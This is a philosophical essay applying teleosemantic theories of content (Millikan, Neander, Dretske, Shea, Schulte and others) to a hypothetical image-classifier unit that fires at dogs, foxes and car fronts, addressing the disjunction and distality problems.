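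Training probably doesn't need random variation to give a detector a function, because the definition of a selected effect requires only that past effects explain why an item is there. A more serious difference is that natural selection acts on many organisms that vary and reproduce, while training usually changes a single network step by step. Justin Garson argues that selection can work without reproduction, by keeping some items and losing others, so some processes in the brain would count as selection. Training fits even this looser definition imperfectly, because it doesn't involve trying out rival networks and keeping the best. A defender could answer that training is a form of learning, which Dretske and David Papineau already accepted as a source of functions.

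Goldstein and Levinstein assign functions to whole settings of the weights, but the content of R requires a function for a single unit. It helps that training adjusts each weight separately. Suppose R receives a signal *s* through a connection with weight *w*. Then

change in *w* = −(step size) × average of (*e* × *s*),

where the average covers the training photographs, and *e* is how much the loss would change for each unit of increase in R's activation. When *e* is negative, a stronger response from R would help. *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience* (2016) puts forward the hypothesis that brains do something similar, adjusting each neuron so that it contributes to an overall result.

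The table applies the formula to R at one moment in training, with invented values for *e*. For simplicity, it treats all photographs of one kind alike. The last column is −(share × *e* × *s*), so a positive number means these photographs increase the weight.

| Photographs | Share of all inputs | *e* | Connection | *s* | Push on the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 10% | −0.10 | snout | 1.0 | +0.0100 |
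| Foxes | 2% | +0.20 | snout | 0.8 | −0.0032 |
| Car fronts | 5% | −0.08 | grille | 1.0 | +0.0040 |

Increasing R's activation hurts twice as much on a fox as it helps on a dog, but dogs are five times as common. The snout weight therefore rises, and R responds more strongly to both animals. As the network gets better at recognising dogs, a stronger response to them helps less. When *e* for dogs has shrunk to −0.032, the effects of dogs and foxes on the snout weight cancel out, and the weight stops changing. R still responds to foxes, but only as a side effect of its response to dogs, much as the heart's noise is a side effect of pumping.

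The value of *e* depends on the rest of the network. R's response to car fronts lowers the loss only because the "car" output combines R with a unit for wheels. Organs depend on each other in the same way. A heart would be useless without blood vessels, but it still has its own function.

Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, doubts that a process like this can produce representation. Training may give a network states that compress patterns in its data, but Wu argues that to represent anything, a system must also use its states according to what they are about. Wu also argues that teleosemantics assumes such a system instead of explaining how it arises. If Wu is right, R may not represent anything. But Wu separates the question of whether a state represents anything from the question of what determines its content, and the disjunction problem raises the second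 question.

### What R was selected for

If training can give R functions, they include responding to dogs and responding to car fronts, because both lowered the loss. Responding to foxes raised it, so firing at a fox is an error. R can have both functions, as many organs do, and its content is then "dog or car front". That content is disjunctive because of how R was trained, not because every firing has to count as true.

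Unlike the results of the correlational measures, this result does not depend on how often R fires at foxes. Even if R fired at half of all foxes, those responses would still be errors if training had penalised each of them. An engineer who sets R's activation by hand changes neither R's history nor its content.

*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, an online dialogue for researchers who study the insides of networks, argues that they may describe an activation as polysemantic when it is simply wrong sometimes. For example, an activation that training optimised to occur when horses are present may also occur for a cow at night. To distinguish error from polysemanticity, researchers would have to examine what training favoured. Developers can save a network's weights and measure its loss throughout training, so its training history is far easier to recover than a toad's evolutionary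 history.

On Neander's own theory, it is less clear that R's firing at a fox is false. R responds to snouts and fur, and can detect dogs only by how they look. If R's function is to respond to a certain pattern of snout and fur, and a fox shows that pattern, R has done what training favoured it for, like the toad that snaps at a strip of card. A defender could reply that training reduced R's response to foxes, so R's function is to respond to the looks that distinguish dogs. That reply makes R's firing false when the fox differs visibly from any dog, but not when the fox is photographed so that it looks exactly like one. To count R's firing at such a photograph as false, a theory has to appeal to the label or to what the network does with the signal.

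### The designer's purpose

The designers of an image classifier want it to name what is in a photograph, and their purpose could give it a function without any selection. People accept, for example, that a computer's trackpad is for moving the cursor because somebody designed it to do that. Nicholas Shea, whose theory of representation Landau and Keren recommend for artificial systems, counts both design and learning as sources of functions.

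Explaining R's content by the designer's purpose has two problems. The purpose already has content, like the teacher's intentions in Fodor's reply to Dretske. It also applies much more clearly to the network's outputs than to its hidden units, since nobody intended R to respond to dogs or car fronts.

The two sources of function can also conflict. Suppose the people who labelled the training photographs had mistakenly marked every fox as a dog. R's response to foxes would have lowered the loss, so by its training history R would represent foxes as well. The designers, who wanted a program that recognises dogs, would call the same response an error. Both judgements are reasonable, but only the first is about what R came to do in the network, since the second is about whether the network suits its users.

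One commenter on the online dialogue thinks that neither optimisation nor purpose explains what a perceptual mistake is, because people can mistake a comet for a star even if the difference has never mattered to anyone's survival. The commenter suggests that a "horse" activation is mistaken when it leads to false predictions, for example about what a torch would reveal. R makes no such predictions. The closest equivalent is the label the network gives the photograph, and by that standard R is usually wrong about foxes and right about cars.

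### Swampman and the accidental network

Swampman, which Usher used to defend statistical theories, comes from Donald Davidson, who in 1987 imagined an accidental duplicate of himself. Davidson's friends would notice no difference, but according to the historical theories, Swampman has no beliefs and does not see anything as being any particular way.

The equivalent for R is a unit in an untrained network that happens to have the same weights. An ordinary copy of a trained network is different because its weights result from the original's training. The accidental network has no such history, so although its unit fires at the same photographs as R, on the historical view its response to a dog is not correct and its response to a fox is not an error.

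Defenders of the view that content depends on selection history have several replies about Swampman. Neander argued that in nature anything this intricately organised is a product of selection, so people habitually assume functions even in an imaginary case where there are none. She and Ruth Millikan, another leading teleosemanticist, compared content with water. Before chemists discovered that water is H2O, people could imagine water made of something else, but they were imagining something impossible. Papineau allowed that Swampman might have thoughts, but said that teleosemantics explains what thoughts are in the actual world, where there are no Swampmen. Critics answer that defenders of a theory of what content *is* cannot set possible cases aside so easily.

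The accidental network is less troubling for the historical view than Swampman is. Much of the resistance to that view comes from the belief that Swampman would be conscious, and so things would seem a certain way to him. Few people believe the same of a plain image classifier.

Shea accepts that Swampman has no settled contents at first but thinks he would gain them through interaction and feedback. If someone began to train the accidental network on R's photographs, its weights might hardly change, since the pushes from dogs and foxes would already balance. But those pushes would now help explain why the weights stayed as they were. In biology, selection can similarly preserve a trait by removing harmful mutations.

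Some philosophers define functions without appeal to history. *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics* (Hundertmark 2023) examines two such theories. Bence Nanay holds that a trait has the function of doing whatever *would* contribute to the organism's fitness. If we replace fitness with low loss, R and its accidental twin have the same functions, because the same responses would lower the loss in both. Timothy Schroeder holds that functions come from regulation, as when a body corrects its own temperature. On his theory, a mechanism that produces a representation must be disposed to change the representation when it does not match the world. R's network has no such disposition once its weights are fixed, so Schroeder's theory seems to deny content even to R.

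Hundertmark argues that all theories of this kind face a dilemma because they rely on what a system is disposed to do. A sugar cube wrapped in plastic would not dissolve if dropped in water, but we still call it soluble because it would dissolve in standard conditions. If an ahistorical theory bases content only on a system's actual circumstances, content disappears too easily. For instance, if an engineer disconnected R from the "dog" output, firing at dogs would no longer lower the loss, and R would stop representing them. A theory can avoid this by basing content on standard conditions, in which R has its usual connections. But Hundertmark thinks that selection or design is the most plausible source of such standards. R's training could explain why those connections are standard for R, but its accidental twin has no history that could explain why any connections would be standard for it.

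## Content as what makes use of the signal succeed

On Ruth Millikan's and David Papineau's theories, what a detector's signal represents depends on the mechanism that uses the signal. That mechanism can do its job properly only if the world is a certain way, and the signal represents the world as being that way. The network's "dog" output gives a wrong answer when it relies on R's response to a fox, so the response is false however doglike the fox looks. Neander's theory, by contrast, does not count the response as false if the fox looks exactly like a dog.

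### Producers and consumers

Millikan presented her theory in *Language, Thought and Other Biological Categories* (1984) and more briefly in "Biosemantics" (1989). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, a representation always passes from a producer, which generates it, to one or more consumers, which respond to it. Natural selection or learning has shaped the producer and consumers to work together. They may be whole animals, as when a beaver slaps the water with its tail and nearby beavers dive for cover, or parts of one animal. For example, a frog's visual system produces a signal when a small, dark thing moves past, and the mechanism that shoots out the tongue consumes the signal.

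To find what a signal represents, Millikan's theory works backwards from the consumer:

1. Identify the consumer's function.
2. Look at the past occasions on which consumers performed this function and so helped to preserve their kind. Millikan calls the way they worked on those occasions the "Normal" way, with a capital N, because it concerns history and not what usually happens.
3. Find what the signal had to correspond to on those occasions for the consumer to succeed in that way.

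Beavers dive when another beaver splashes its tail on the water. Diving saved them when a predator was near, so the splash represents danger. It also represents where and when the danger is, since a splash in one place at noon corresponds to danger there at noon. Millikan requires this kind of systematic correspondence, in which a change in the signal goes with a change in what it represents. In the honeybee's waggle dance, for example, the direction and length of the dancer's run correspond to the direction and distance of nectar.

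### Signals that are usually false

The occasions that explain a consumer's survival may be rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dive costs a beaver 1 unit of energy and saves it the equivalent of 50 units when a predator is near. If *p* is the proportion of splashes that occur when there is danger, then

average gain from diving = 50*p* − 1.

Diving is beneficial on average whenever *p* is above 0.02. If nine splashes in ten are false alarms, the average gain is still 4 units, all of it from the true alarms. The splash therefore represents danger even when most splashes are false alarms. Millikan requires only that the signal was true often enough for its consumers to benefit, whereas Dretske required it to make its content certain, at least during learning.

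Danger also does not have to be the cause that correlates best with the splash. If drifting logs set off splashes more reliably than predators did, the splash would still not mean "log", because diving away from logs never helped a beaver. The same reasoning deals with the problem droneflies raised for Usher. Avoiding an insect helped predators when the insect could sting, so a predator's state represents something that stings, even where harmless mimics set off that state more reliably than bees do.

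### The frog's food

A frog's tongue mechanism has the function of supplying food. It succeeded in the past when the signal that triggers it corresponded to food within reach, so on Millikan's theory the signal represents frog food at a certain place and time. If a dark pellet sets off the signal, the signal is false. Light from the fly and the image on the retina also came before every successful catch, but the signal doesn't represent them because they don't feed the frog.

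The frog needed oxygen and gravity as well as food, and it would have done badly if the fly was infected or a crow was standing nearby. Several interpreters exclude oxygen and gravity, which are present whether or not the signal occurs, by restricting the content to conditions specific to the signal. Infection and crows are harder to exclude. Neander argued that Millikan's theory makes the content "food that is not infected, with no crow nearby", and so on, rather than just "food". Millikan replied that a signal can have such specific content only if its producer is sensitive to something that carries information about those further conditions, and nothing reaching the frog's eye carries information about infection. Content then depends on the producer as well as the consumer, and Millikan rejects the common view that her theory derives it from consumers alone.

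Paul Pietroski objected to Millikan's theory with an invented species, the kimu. They are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state caused by red things. They enjoy the state, so each morning they climb a hill to see the red sunrise, and this happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Selection favours the mutation only for that reason. On Millikan's theory the state means something like "no snorf here", although the kimu may never have seen a snorf and would walk up to a red flag planted among the snorf. Pietroski thought it obvious that the state represents red.

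Millikan accepted the result and answered that a state need not represent what causes it. Otherwise, she argued, a tortoise could never represent food as nourishing, because nourishment is invisible. Her answer is reasonable for food but less convincing for the kimu, whose visits to the flag are easier to explain if they are looking for red. Neander and Peter Schulte raise a related objection from vision science. The field generally holds that the visual system represents an object's surface features before any deeper property that matters for survival, but Millikan's theory seems to imply that in simple animals it represents only the deeper property.

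### Artiga's solution

"Food" is also only one description of what made the frog succeed. The prey was nutritious, but it was also a fly and small enough to swallow. Artiga argues in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* that Millikan's theory rules out the light on the retina as the signal's content but does not settle which of these properties of the prey the signal represents, because each helps explain why the consumer succeeded.

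Artiga's main example is a group of neurons in dragonflies that fire only when a small target moves in a particular direction across part of the visual field. Their firing steers the dragonfly towards the target, and it catches its prey about 95% of the time. Suppose for simplicity that dragonflies eat only mosquitoes. Their past success was then due partly to the prey being a mosquito, being small, being nutritious and not being poisonous. Artiga proposes that the signal represents whichever of these properties best explains why the others occur together. He compares cystic fibrosis, which explains why a patient has both inflamed lungs and fertility problems, though neither of those explains the other. Being a mosquito explains why the prey is small, has wings and is good to eat, while being small explains none of the rest, so on his account the neurons represent mosquitoes.

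By the same rule, a toad that snaps at a piece of cardboard falsely represents a fly. Artiga follows Martínez in looking at how the candidate contents are related, but drops Martínez's requirement that the content be a natural kind, since some states may simply represent red.

Real dragonflies also eat aphids, leafhoppers and many other insects. Being an aphid explains why a particular catch was small and nutritious, but it doesn't explain why other catches were mosquitoes. Artiga accepts that the content is something like "aphid or mosquito or leafhopper", which he calls "slightly disjunctive". He adds that "bug" would be approximately accurate if the list is long enough. Someone who prefers "food" will not be persuaded, and Artiga admits that it is hard to find an independent way to settle which content is right. But his result matters for R because it shows that a theory can allow an "or"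 in a detector's content without including everything that sets the detector off.

### Papineau on beliefs and desires

Papineau originally explained beliefs through the desires they help to satisfy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that a desire represents the effect that selection or learning favoured it for producing. A belief represents, roughly, the condition that guarantees actions based on it will satisfy the desires it works with. Suppose a belief leads a hungry person to look in the fridge, and looking there will satisfy the hunger only if the fridge contains food. The belief then represents that there is food in the fridge.

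People never act on one belief alone, though. The hungry person also has beliefs about where the fridge is and how to open it. Papineau therefore applied his rule to whole sets of beliefs. To work out what a single belief contributes, he compared the sets that include it. True beliefs don't guarantee success, because success also depends on things like gravity, and the person may have no beliefs about those. His account of desires has trouble with new ones, such as a wish to bury a broken phone under a magnolia tree, which past selection could not have favoured. He could reply that people build such desires out of concepts that got their contents from older desires and beliefs.

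An image classifier has no desires, but in 2016 Papineau proposed a more general account that covers simpler systems. On this account, a signal's content is the condition that ensures the consumer's response fulfils the *specific function* of the system made up of producer and consumer. He had introduced specific functions to deal with long chains of effects. Eating, for example, leads to nourishment and eventually to offspring. The specific function is roughly the most immediate effect that still counts as that particular part's job. For the "dog" output, it would be giving a high score to photographs of dogs, rather than making the program popular with its users.

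### Shea's task functions

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, starts from what representations explain. Correct ones explain success and incorrect ones explain failure, as when a man misses his train because he thought it was not yet eight o'clock. Shea treats the disjunction problem as part of a wider problem of determinacy, and he asks a theory to make contents only as precise as these explanations require. His theory has these conditions:

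- The system produces some outcome robustly, which means in response to a range of inputs and in a range of circumstances. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes fails this condition. It meets the condition, just barely, if a change in the light also makes the flowers close.
- Some process has stabilised the outcome. Natural selection can do this, and so can learning from feedback, or the outcome's contribution to an organism's own survival. Alternatively, somebody designed the system to produce the outcome. An outcome that is robust and either stabilised or designed is what Shea calls a task function.
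- Parts inside the system stand in useful relations to the world. One such relation is correlation, and another is a shared structure, like that between a map and a town.
- The content of a part is the condition whose correlation with it directly explains how the system performs its task function, or the corresponding condition where the relation is one of structure.

Shea's theory resembles Millikan's and Papineau's but does not require a separate producer and consumer. Landau and Keren describe Shea as emphasising the "downstream consumers" of representations, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits his theory with also covering systems too interconnected to divide into producers and consumers. Some critics think his conditions count too many systems as having representations, and others doubt that the distinction he draws matters for explanation. The encyclopedia also raises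 the question of whether his theory inherits the problem of overly specific contents.

In a later paper, *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, Shea (2021) applies these ideas to a network that learns to label one set of images "train" and another "cherry". The network easily meets the conditions for a task function, because it gives the output "cherry" for many different images, feedback during training stabilised this response, and people designed the network to produce it. Between the pixels and the label, each layer transforms one pattern of activity into another. Shea holds that these patterns across a layer represent, "not the activity of individual nodes", because training shaped how the network gets from whole regions of possible images to the right labels, and the network does this through the patterns. Each unit only does the same kind of arithmetic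 wherever it is in the network.

The requirement that a correlation explain performance *directly* matters in a network with many layers. An early unit that detects curved edges helps the network label dogs, and may also correlate weakly with them. Its correlation with edges is enough to explain its contribution, because later units determine whether the edges belong to a dog. If content depended only on the network's final success, the unit might represent dogs, and Neander and Schulte's complaint about the frog would apply here too.

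### Mallory on word embeddings

Mallory's *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* (2026) applies the consumer-based approach in detail to an algorithm for language. A word embedding is a list of numbers that a program uses in place of a word. The test case is Tomáš Mikolov's 2013 Word2Vec algorithm, according to Umeå University's *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, a summary of a talk on the same project. In one version of Word2Vec, a small network learns to predict which words appear near a given word, and the numbers it learns for each word become that word's embedding.

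Mallory argues that an embedding is what Millikan calls a pushmi-pullyu representation, one that both describes and directs. A bee's dance, for example, describes where nectar is and directs other bees to fly there. In Mallory's view, an embedding describes facts about the contexts in which its word appears. This fits Millikan's general approach, since a prediction about neighbouring words can succeed reliably only if the numbers it uses match such facts. On this view, the embedding for "dog" describes how people use the word "dog", not dogs themselves.

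He also argues that embeddings meet Millikan's requirement of systematic correspondence, because changes from one embedding to another correspond to changes in what they represent. For example, replacing the embedding for "cat" with the one for "dog" changes what is represented from facts about where "cat" appears to facts about where "dog" appears. He distinguishes the content of an embedding from the contents of its features, so knowing what the whole list of numbers represents does not by itself tell us what any feature represents.

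Much of this applies to image units. Training can shape producers and consumers inside a network without evolution, and R's firing corresponds to something in the photograph the network has just received, much as the beaver's splash corresponds to danger at a particular place and time. R might also count as directing the network, since its firing raises the "dog" and "car" scores. However, Mallory's distinction between an embedding and its features matters here because R is only one unit among many in its layer. We could know what the layer's whole pattern of activity represents without knowing what R represents.

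The main difference is in what counts as success. Word2Vec's training text contains the neighbouring words that the program has to predict. A photograph contains no label, so training rewards the "dog" output for matching one that people added. Strictly, then, the output's success required the photograph to have the label "dog", and R might represent something about labels, as an embedding represents something about words. By Artiga's rule, however, the dog is a better candidate for the content than the label, because the dog's presence explains why people applied the label, and not the other way round. This reply depends on the labels mostly matching the animals. In the earlier case of foxes labelled as dogs, the rule would favour "dog or fox".

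### What R's two consumers need

R's two consumers are the "dog" output, which also uses the fur unit, and the "car" output, which also uses the wheel unit. Millikan allows a signal to have several consumers, but her beavers all need the same thing from a splash, whereas R's consumers succeed under different conditions. If R's content had to be a condition under which both succeed, it would be "dog *and* car front", which almost no photograph satisfies and which played no part in training. That leaves three readings. R could mean "dog or car front", it could mean "dog" to one output and "car front" to the other, or only the combination of R and another unit could have content.

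The table compares the readings that give R a content of its own. The last row shows the share of R's firings that are true on each reading, calculated from the earlier figures.

| What makes R fire | "dog or car front" | "dog", for the "dog" output | "car front", for the "car" output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dog | true | true | false |
| A fox | false | false | false |
| A car front | true | false | true |
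| True firings | 89% | 67% | 22% |

All these readings count R's response to a fox as an error, however closely the fox resembles a dog. This is because relying on R never led either output to a right answer when the photograph showed a fox.

Read literally, Millikan's theory supports a separate content for each consumer. The "dog" output did its job when there was a dog, and the "car" output when there was a car front, so each output gives R a different condition to meet. R would then be false 78% of the time for the "car" output, but this is no objection, since a beaver's splash can be false more often than that. However, every firing at a dog or a car front would be true for one output and false for the other, even when the network answers correctly. A false splash makes beavers waste energy on a dive. By contrast, when R fires at a car front, it raises the "dog" score a little, but the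 fur unit does not fire and the network does not answer "dog". The supposed error explains no failure, so by Shea's standard we have little reason to call it an error.

The reading on which only combinations have content describes the network's behaviour more closely. Suppose the fur unit fires at every dog and fox, at no car fronts, and at one in ten of the other photographs that make R fire. When R and the fur unit fire together, there is a dog in about 93% of cases and a fox in about 6%. The output succeeds only if there is a dog, so the pair represents a dog and misrepresents when it fires at a fox. By similar reasoning, R and the wheel unit together represent a car front.

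But we can still ask what R adds to each pair, and Papineau's method of comparing sets of beliefs suggests an answer. R belongs to one pair that succeeds with dogs and another that succeeds with car fronts. If R contributes "dog or car front", the fur unit "something furry" and the wheel unit "something with wheels", then each pair gets the right content:

- a dog or car front that is furry is a dog;
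- a dog or car front that has wheels is a car front.

If R contributed only "dog", R and the wheel unit together would mean "dog with wheels". If R contributed "dog or fox or car front", R and the fur unit together would mean "dog or fox", which would not ensure that the answer "dog" was right. Adding teapots to R's content would not change what either pair means, because teapots have neither fur nor wheels. But none of the network's right answers depended on R firing at a teapot, so teapots do not help explain its success.

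Artiga's rule gives the same disjunction less directly. Neither item on the list explains the other, as with his dragonflies. But the mosquito and the aphid are both small and nutritious, and one consumer needed both properties, whereas dogs and car fronts share no property that either output needed. His conditions also require that the properties behind a consumer's success tend to occur together, and dogs and car fronts do not. R therefore meets the conditions only if we apply them to each output separately and join the results with "or".

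R's firing makes both a dog and a car front more likely, and these correlations matter for Shea because they help to explain how the network labels dogs and cars correctly. R's firing also makes a fox more likely, but that correlation explains only mistakes. "Dog or car front" therefore fits Shea's rule if R represents anything by itself. According to his 2021 paper, it may not, because the representation is the pattern across the whole layer. If R, the fur unit and the wheel unit are in the same layer, a pattern in which R and the fur unit are active could represent a dog, and "dog or car front" would describe only what R contributes to such patterns.

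## Why the object and not the image: distal-cause accounts

Both "dog" and "dog or car front" refer to things that stood in front of the camera. But a dog can make R fire only through a chain of causes:

dog → reflected light → camera sensor → pixel values → earlier units → R

The distality problem is to explain why R represents the dog and not one of the links in the causal chain between the dog and R. Philosophers call the object at the far end of the chain the distal cause, and the links closer to the detector proximal causes. The problem applies to people too. Someone who sees a chair across the room represents a solid object some distance away. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a person who represented only the light from the chair would not try to walk over and sit on it.

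Whether R represents the dog or its image is a separate question from whether R represents only dogs or also foxes that look like them. A fox takes the dog's place at the start of the causal chain, whereas the pixel pattern is a stage through which the dog affects R. Garson, in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, uses the toad's prey-detecting cells to separate the two questions. People can agree that the cells represent the worm and not its image on the retina, and still disagree about which of the worm's properties the cells represent. Similarly, a theory could show that R represents an animal in the world without settling whether R represents dogs or anything that looks like a dog.

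No single pixel pattern is present every time a dog makes R fire, because photographs show dogs near or far, in sun or in shade. But R could still represent all these patterns joined with "or", since one item on that list is present every time. The distality problem then becomes a disjunction problem in which the unwanted items are images instead of foxes. The list also fits R's firing better than "dog" does, by the correlational measures discussed earlier.

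### Many routes to one state

Dretske's 1986 answer starts from animals that can detect the same thing in more than one way. In Garson's example, a kangaroo rat can recognise a rattlesnake by sight or by sound, and either produces the same internal state. Since the retinal image and the sound of the rattle trigger the state equally well, it is no more about one than the other. Both come from the snake, so on Dretske's account the state represents the snake.

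But the disjunction "snake image or rattling sound" is common to these occasions too, so Dretske also required an ability to learn new signs. If the rat later learns to recognise rattlesnakes by smell, the old disjunction is incomplete, but the state still indicates rattlesnakes. Dretske concluded that only the distal content stays the same over time.

At any moment, though, the list of stimuli is finite, so a critic could say that the state has a different disjunctive content at each stage of the rat's life. Garson thinks Dretske invited this objection by talking about contents that vary or stay the same over time. In Garson's view, the mechanism's function is to produce the state in response to whatever stimuli learning recruits, not to respond to a particular finite list at any stage.

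But "whatever stimulus learning has recruited" also describes proximal causes, and it does so at every stage of the rat's life. Suppose the rat learns to respond to the smell of a harmless snake that often lies near rattlesnakes. On Garson's description, the mechanism is working properly when that smell sets off the state, even if there is no rattlesnake nearby. A defender could reply that learning has the function of recruiting signs of rattlesnakes in particular, because only those helped rats to survive. That is plausible, but it explains the content by the benefit of avoiding rattlesnakes, much as Millikan would, and the number of routes no longer matters much. In *Naturalizing Semantics*, a dissertation on Fodor and Dretske, Slater also argues that the appeal to learning fails to show how misrepresentation is possible.

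R can no longer learn new signs of a dog, but during training the list of patterns that made it fire was open, because each adjustment could add or remove patterns. Dretske's argument might still apply to R if content depends on the functions R acquired during training, but it gives R no distal content if content depends on what R can learn now.

### Neander's rule

Neander's answer does not require several routes. She observed that a toad's visual system responds to worms *by* responding to the light they reflect, but does not respond to the light by responding to worms. Her rule for perceptual states, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy formulates it, amounts to the following. A state represents a cause *C*, and not a more proximal cause *Q*, if

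1. selection favoured the system for producing the state in response to *C*, and
2. if selection also favoured the system for producing the state in response to *Q*, it did so because responding to *Q* was a means of responding to *C*, and not the other way round.

The first condition alone would allow both contents, because if selection favoured a system for doing one thing by doing another, it favoured the system for doing both. The second condition excludes the light and the long list of images, because responding to the light or to any image on the list was a means of responding to worms.

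The dependence runs in the same direction in R's training. Training would not have strengthened R's response to the snout pattern if the pattern had appeared only in photographs of teapots, and it would have strengthened the response to a different pattern if dogs had looked different. R came to respond to the snout pattern as a means of responding to dogs, so the rule favours the dog over the pixels.

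According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, Carolyn Price and Marc Artiga both questioned whether the rule is consistent with the rest of Neander's theory. She argues that the toad's cells respond to a worm's appearance and not to the worm as such, because cardboard with the right appearance also sets them off. But if we apply the same test one link further along the causal chain, it implies that the cells respond to the light, since the right pattern of light would set them off even if no object had the right appearance, while an object with that appearance would not set them off in the dark.

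Neander replies, according to Martínez's review of *A Mark of the Mental*, that the distality rule applies only after the rest of the theory, to choose among contents the theory has already accepted. This avoids a contradiction if the theory accepts both the appearance and the light at the earlier stage. Neander does accept both, because she thinks selection favoured responses to both. But she then needs a reason to apply the cardboard test to worms and their appearance and not to the appearance and the light.

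Martínez also objects that Neander cannot rely on information in the mathematical sense. If *X* affects *Z* only by way of *Y*, a theorem called the data-processing inequality states that

*I*(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *Z*),

where *I* is mutual information. The toad's cells therefore carry at least as much information about the light as about the worm's visible features. The difference can be large: R's firing carries about twice as much information about the pixels as about dogs. Neander's own account escapes the theorem because by "information" she means only that one event caused another, but Martínez thinks "causal" would then be a better name for her theory than "informational".

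### Insects that turn red

Peter Schulte pointed out that the rule can also select too distant a cause. In his example, as Garson recounts it, a kind of insect turns red whenever it eats potassium, and toads evolved to snap at these insects only when they are red, because toads need potassium. The toad responds to the potassium by responding to the red colour, and not the other way round. Neander's rule therefore implies that the toad's visual state represents potassium. She holds that such states represent visible features, so she must either change the rule or accept that they can represent hidden properties.

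A worm's nutritional value has no effect on the eye, but the potassium does, because it causes the insect's colour. R's case may be more like the insect's than the worm's, since being a dog causes an animal to have a dog's snout and fur. If Neander's rule selects the potassium as the content instead of the colour, it may also select the dog instead of the doglike appearance, and R's response to a perfectly doglike fox would then be an error. Someone who thinks R represents dogs might welcome this result, but Neander would have to give up her claim that perceptual states represent only visible features.

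### Schulte's three conditions

Schulte (2018), in *Perceiving the World Outside*, kept Neander's basic idea that content depends on what a system has the function of responding to, but proposed a different solution to the distality problem, based on constancy mechanisms. These mechanisms keep a perceptual response stable while the light or image from the same object changes. A tennis ball looks about the same size as it flies towards a player, although its image on the retina grows rapidly. A sheet of white paper looks white both outdoors and in a dim room.

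Schulte's example is the toad, whose prey-detecting cells can fire in response to an object 1 cm high both when its image covers a vertical angle of 2 degrees and when it covers 32 degrees, which puts the object about 29 cm from the eye in the first case and less than 2 cm in the second. A wormlike object was present on all the past occasions that led selection to favour the system, but no single kind of retinal image was. Schulte calls a cause that was present on all those occasions a normal cause.

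He proposed three conditions for a perceptual state to represent a distal cause:

- A constancy mechanism produces the state.
- The content is the most *natural* of the state's normal causes, which Schulte takes to mean the least disjunctive.
- If several normal causes are equally natural, the content is the most *immediate* one, meaning the one closest to the state in the causal chain.

The naturalness condition excludes the long list of retinal images. The immediacy condition selects redness over potassium in the insect case, because the two are equally natural but redness is closer to the toad's response. Immediacy has to be applied last, because otherwise it would select the image over the worm.

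### Garson's objections and Schulte's reply

Garson makes three objections. The first is that Schulte, in appealing to constancy, gives the same reason as Dretske but draws a narrower conclusion from it. Dretske needed only a mechanism that turns many inputs into one internal state. Constancy mechanisms do this within a single sense, such as vision, whereas the rat's state can arise through sight or sound. Garson compares Schulte's move to replacing the claim that knowledge requires true belief with the claim that it requires *justified* true belief, without a new argument.

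Schulte could reply, as Garson notes, that his theory covers only perceptual states, which usually belong to one sense. Garson answers that a more general theory is better, other things being equal. That is a reason to prefer Dretske's version if it works, but it does not show that Schulte's is false.

Garson's second objection is that the naturalness condition is ad hoc. It excludes disjunctive contents by stipulating that contents should not be disjunctive, whereas Dretske appealed to the fact that some animals can learn new signs. The objection is particularly serious for R, because the best candidate so far for its content is disjunctive. If naturalness always favours the least disjunctive cause, it may count against "dog or car front" as well as the list of pixel patterns. Schulte could say that a disjunction of two items is far more natural than one of millions, but the condition would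 still favour "dog" over "dog or car front" if each were a normal cause of R. His definition may prevent this, because a normal cause has to be present on all the relevant occasions, and dogs were absent when training favoured R's response to car fronts.

The third objection is that the red insect case does not raise the distality problem. Everyone agrees that the toad represents the insect, but they disagree about which of its properties the toad represents. Garson finds Schulte's choice of redness plausible, so this objection is more about how to classify the problem than about whether the immediacy condition is correct. He recommends combining Dretske's solution with Neander's general approach.

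Schulte (2022), in *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content*, replied that these criticisms miss their target and that Garson's alternative fails because of an "empirical problem" and a "problem of changing response functions". Both names fit real difficulties for Dretske's solution. The solution applies only if the states in question can recruit new signs, and whether ordinary perceptual states can do so is an empirical question. Each newly recruited smell also changes what the rat's system responds to, so a theory that derives content from such responses has to explain why the state's content does not change too.

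### Balthazar on constancy

Balthazar, in *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*, argues that Schulte's appeal to constancy does not work either. A minor objection is that Schulte's argument requires an animal's ancestors to have actually *used* the constancy mechanism under varying conditions. If they could have recognised a colour in many kinds of light but always lived in the same light, then one pattern of light was present on every occasion that mattered for selection, so it was a normal cause along with the colour. Balthazar admits that Schulte could accept this requirement.

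The main objection concerns how constancy mechanisms work. The light that reaches the eye from a surface depends on both the surface and the lighting:

light returned = reflectance × illumination.

Reflectance is the share of incoming light that a surface reflects, so it is close to 1 for white and lower for grey. The eye receives only the product of reflectance and illumination. Reflected light with an intensity of 3 could come from a white surface under illumination of about 3, or from a grey surface with a reflectance of 0.5 under illumination of 6. The visual system needs more information to tell them apart.

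Balthazar uses an early and very simple proposal, in which the system treats the brightest patch in view as white and judges the other patches relative to it. Suppose a white surface and a grey one fill the view under even illumination of 6, and reflect 6 and 3. If the illumination falls to 3, they reflect 3 and 1.5. The white patch is still twice as bright as the grey one, so the system judges both surfaces as before.

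The white patch now has a single proximal property that stays the same when the lighting changes, namely that it returns the most light of anything in view. This property was present whenever the mechanism correctly identified white, so it qualifies as a normal cause, as does the surface's whiteness. The immediacy condition makes matters worse for Schulte, because the light is closer to the perceptual state than the surface is. His theory therefore depends on whether the surface's colour is more natural than this property of the light.

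Balthazar argues that being the brightest patch is no less natural a property than colour, even though it is a relation to other patches and colour seems to belong to the surface alone. On this view, relations such as distance are as natural as anything, and the physical causes of colour are also relational. An electron absorbs light of a certain energy only if that energy matches the gap between its present energy level and a vacant one. It can absorb visible light if the only vacant level is 2 electron volts higher, but not if that level is 4 electron volts higher. Reflectance is not clearly more natural either, because many different physical structures can produce the same reflectance, and philosophers disagree about whether a property with such varied causes is natural.

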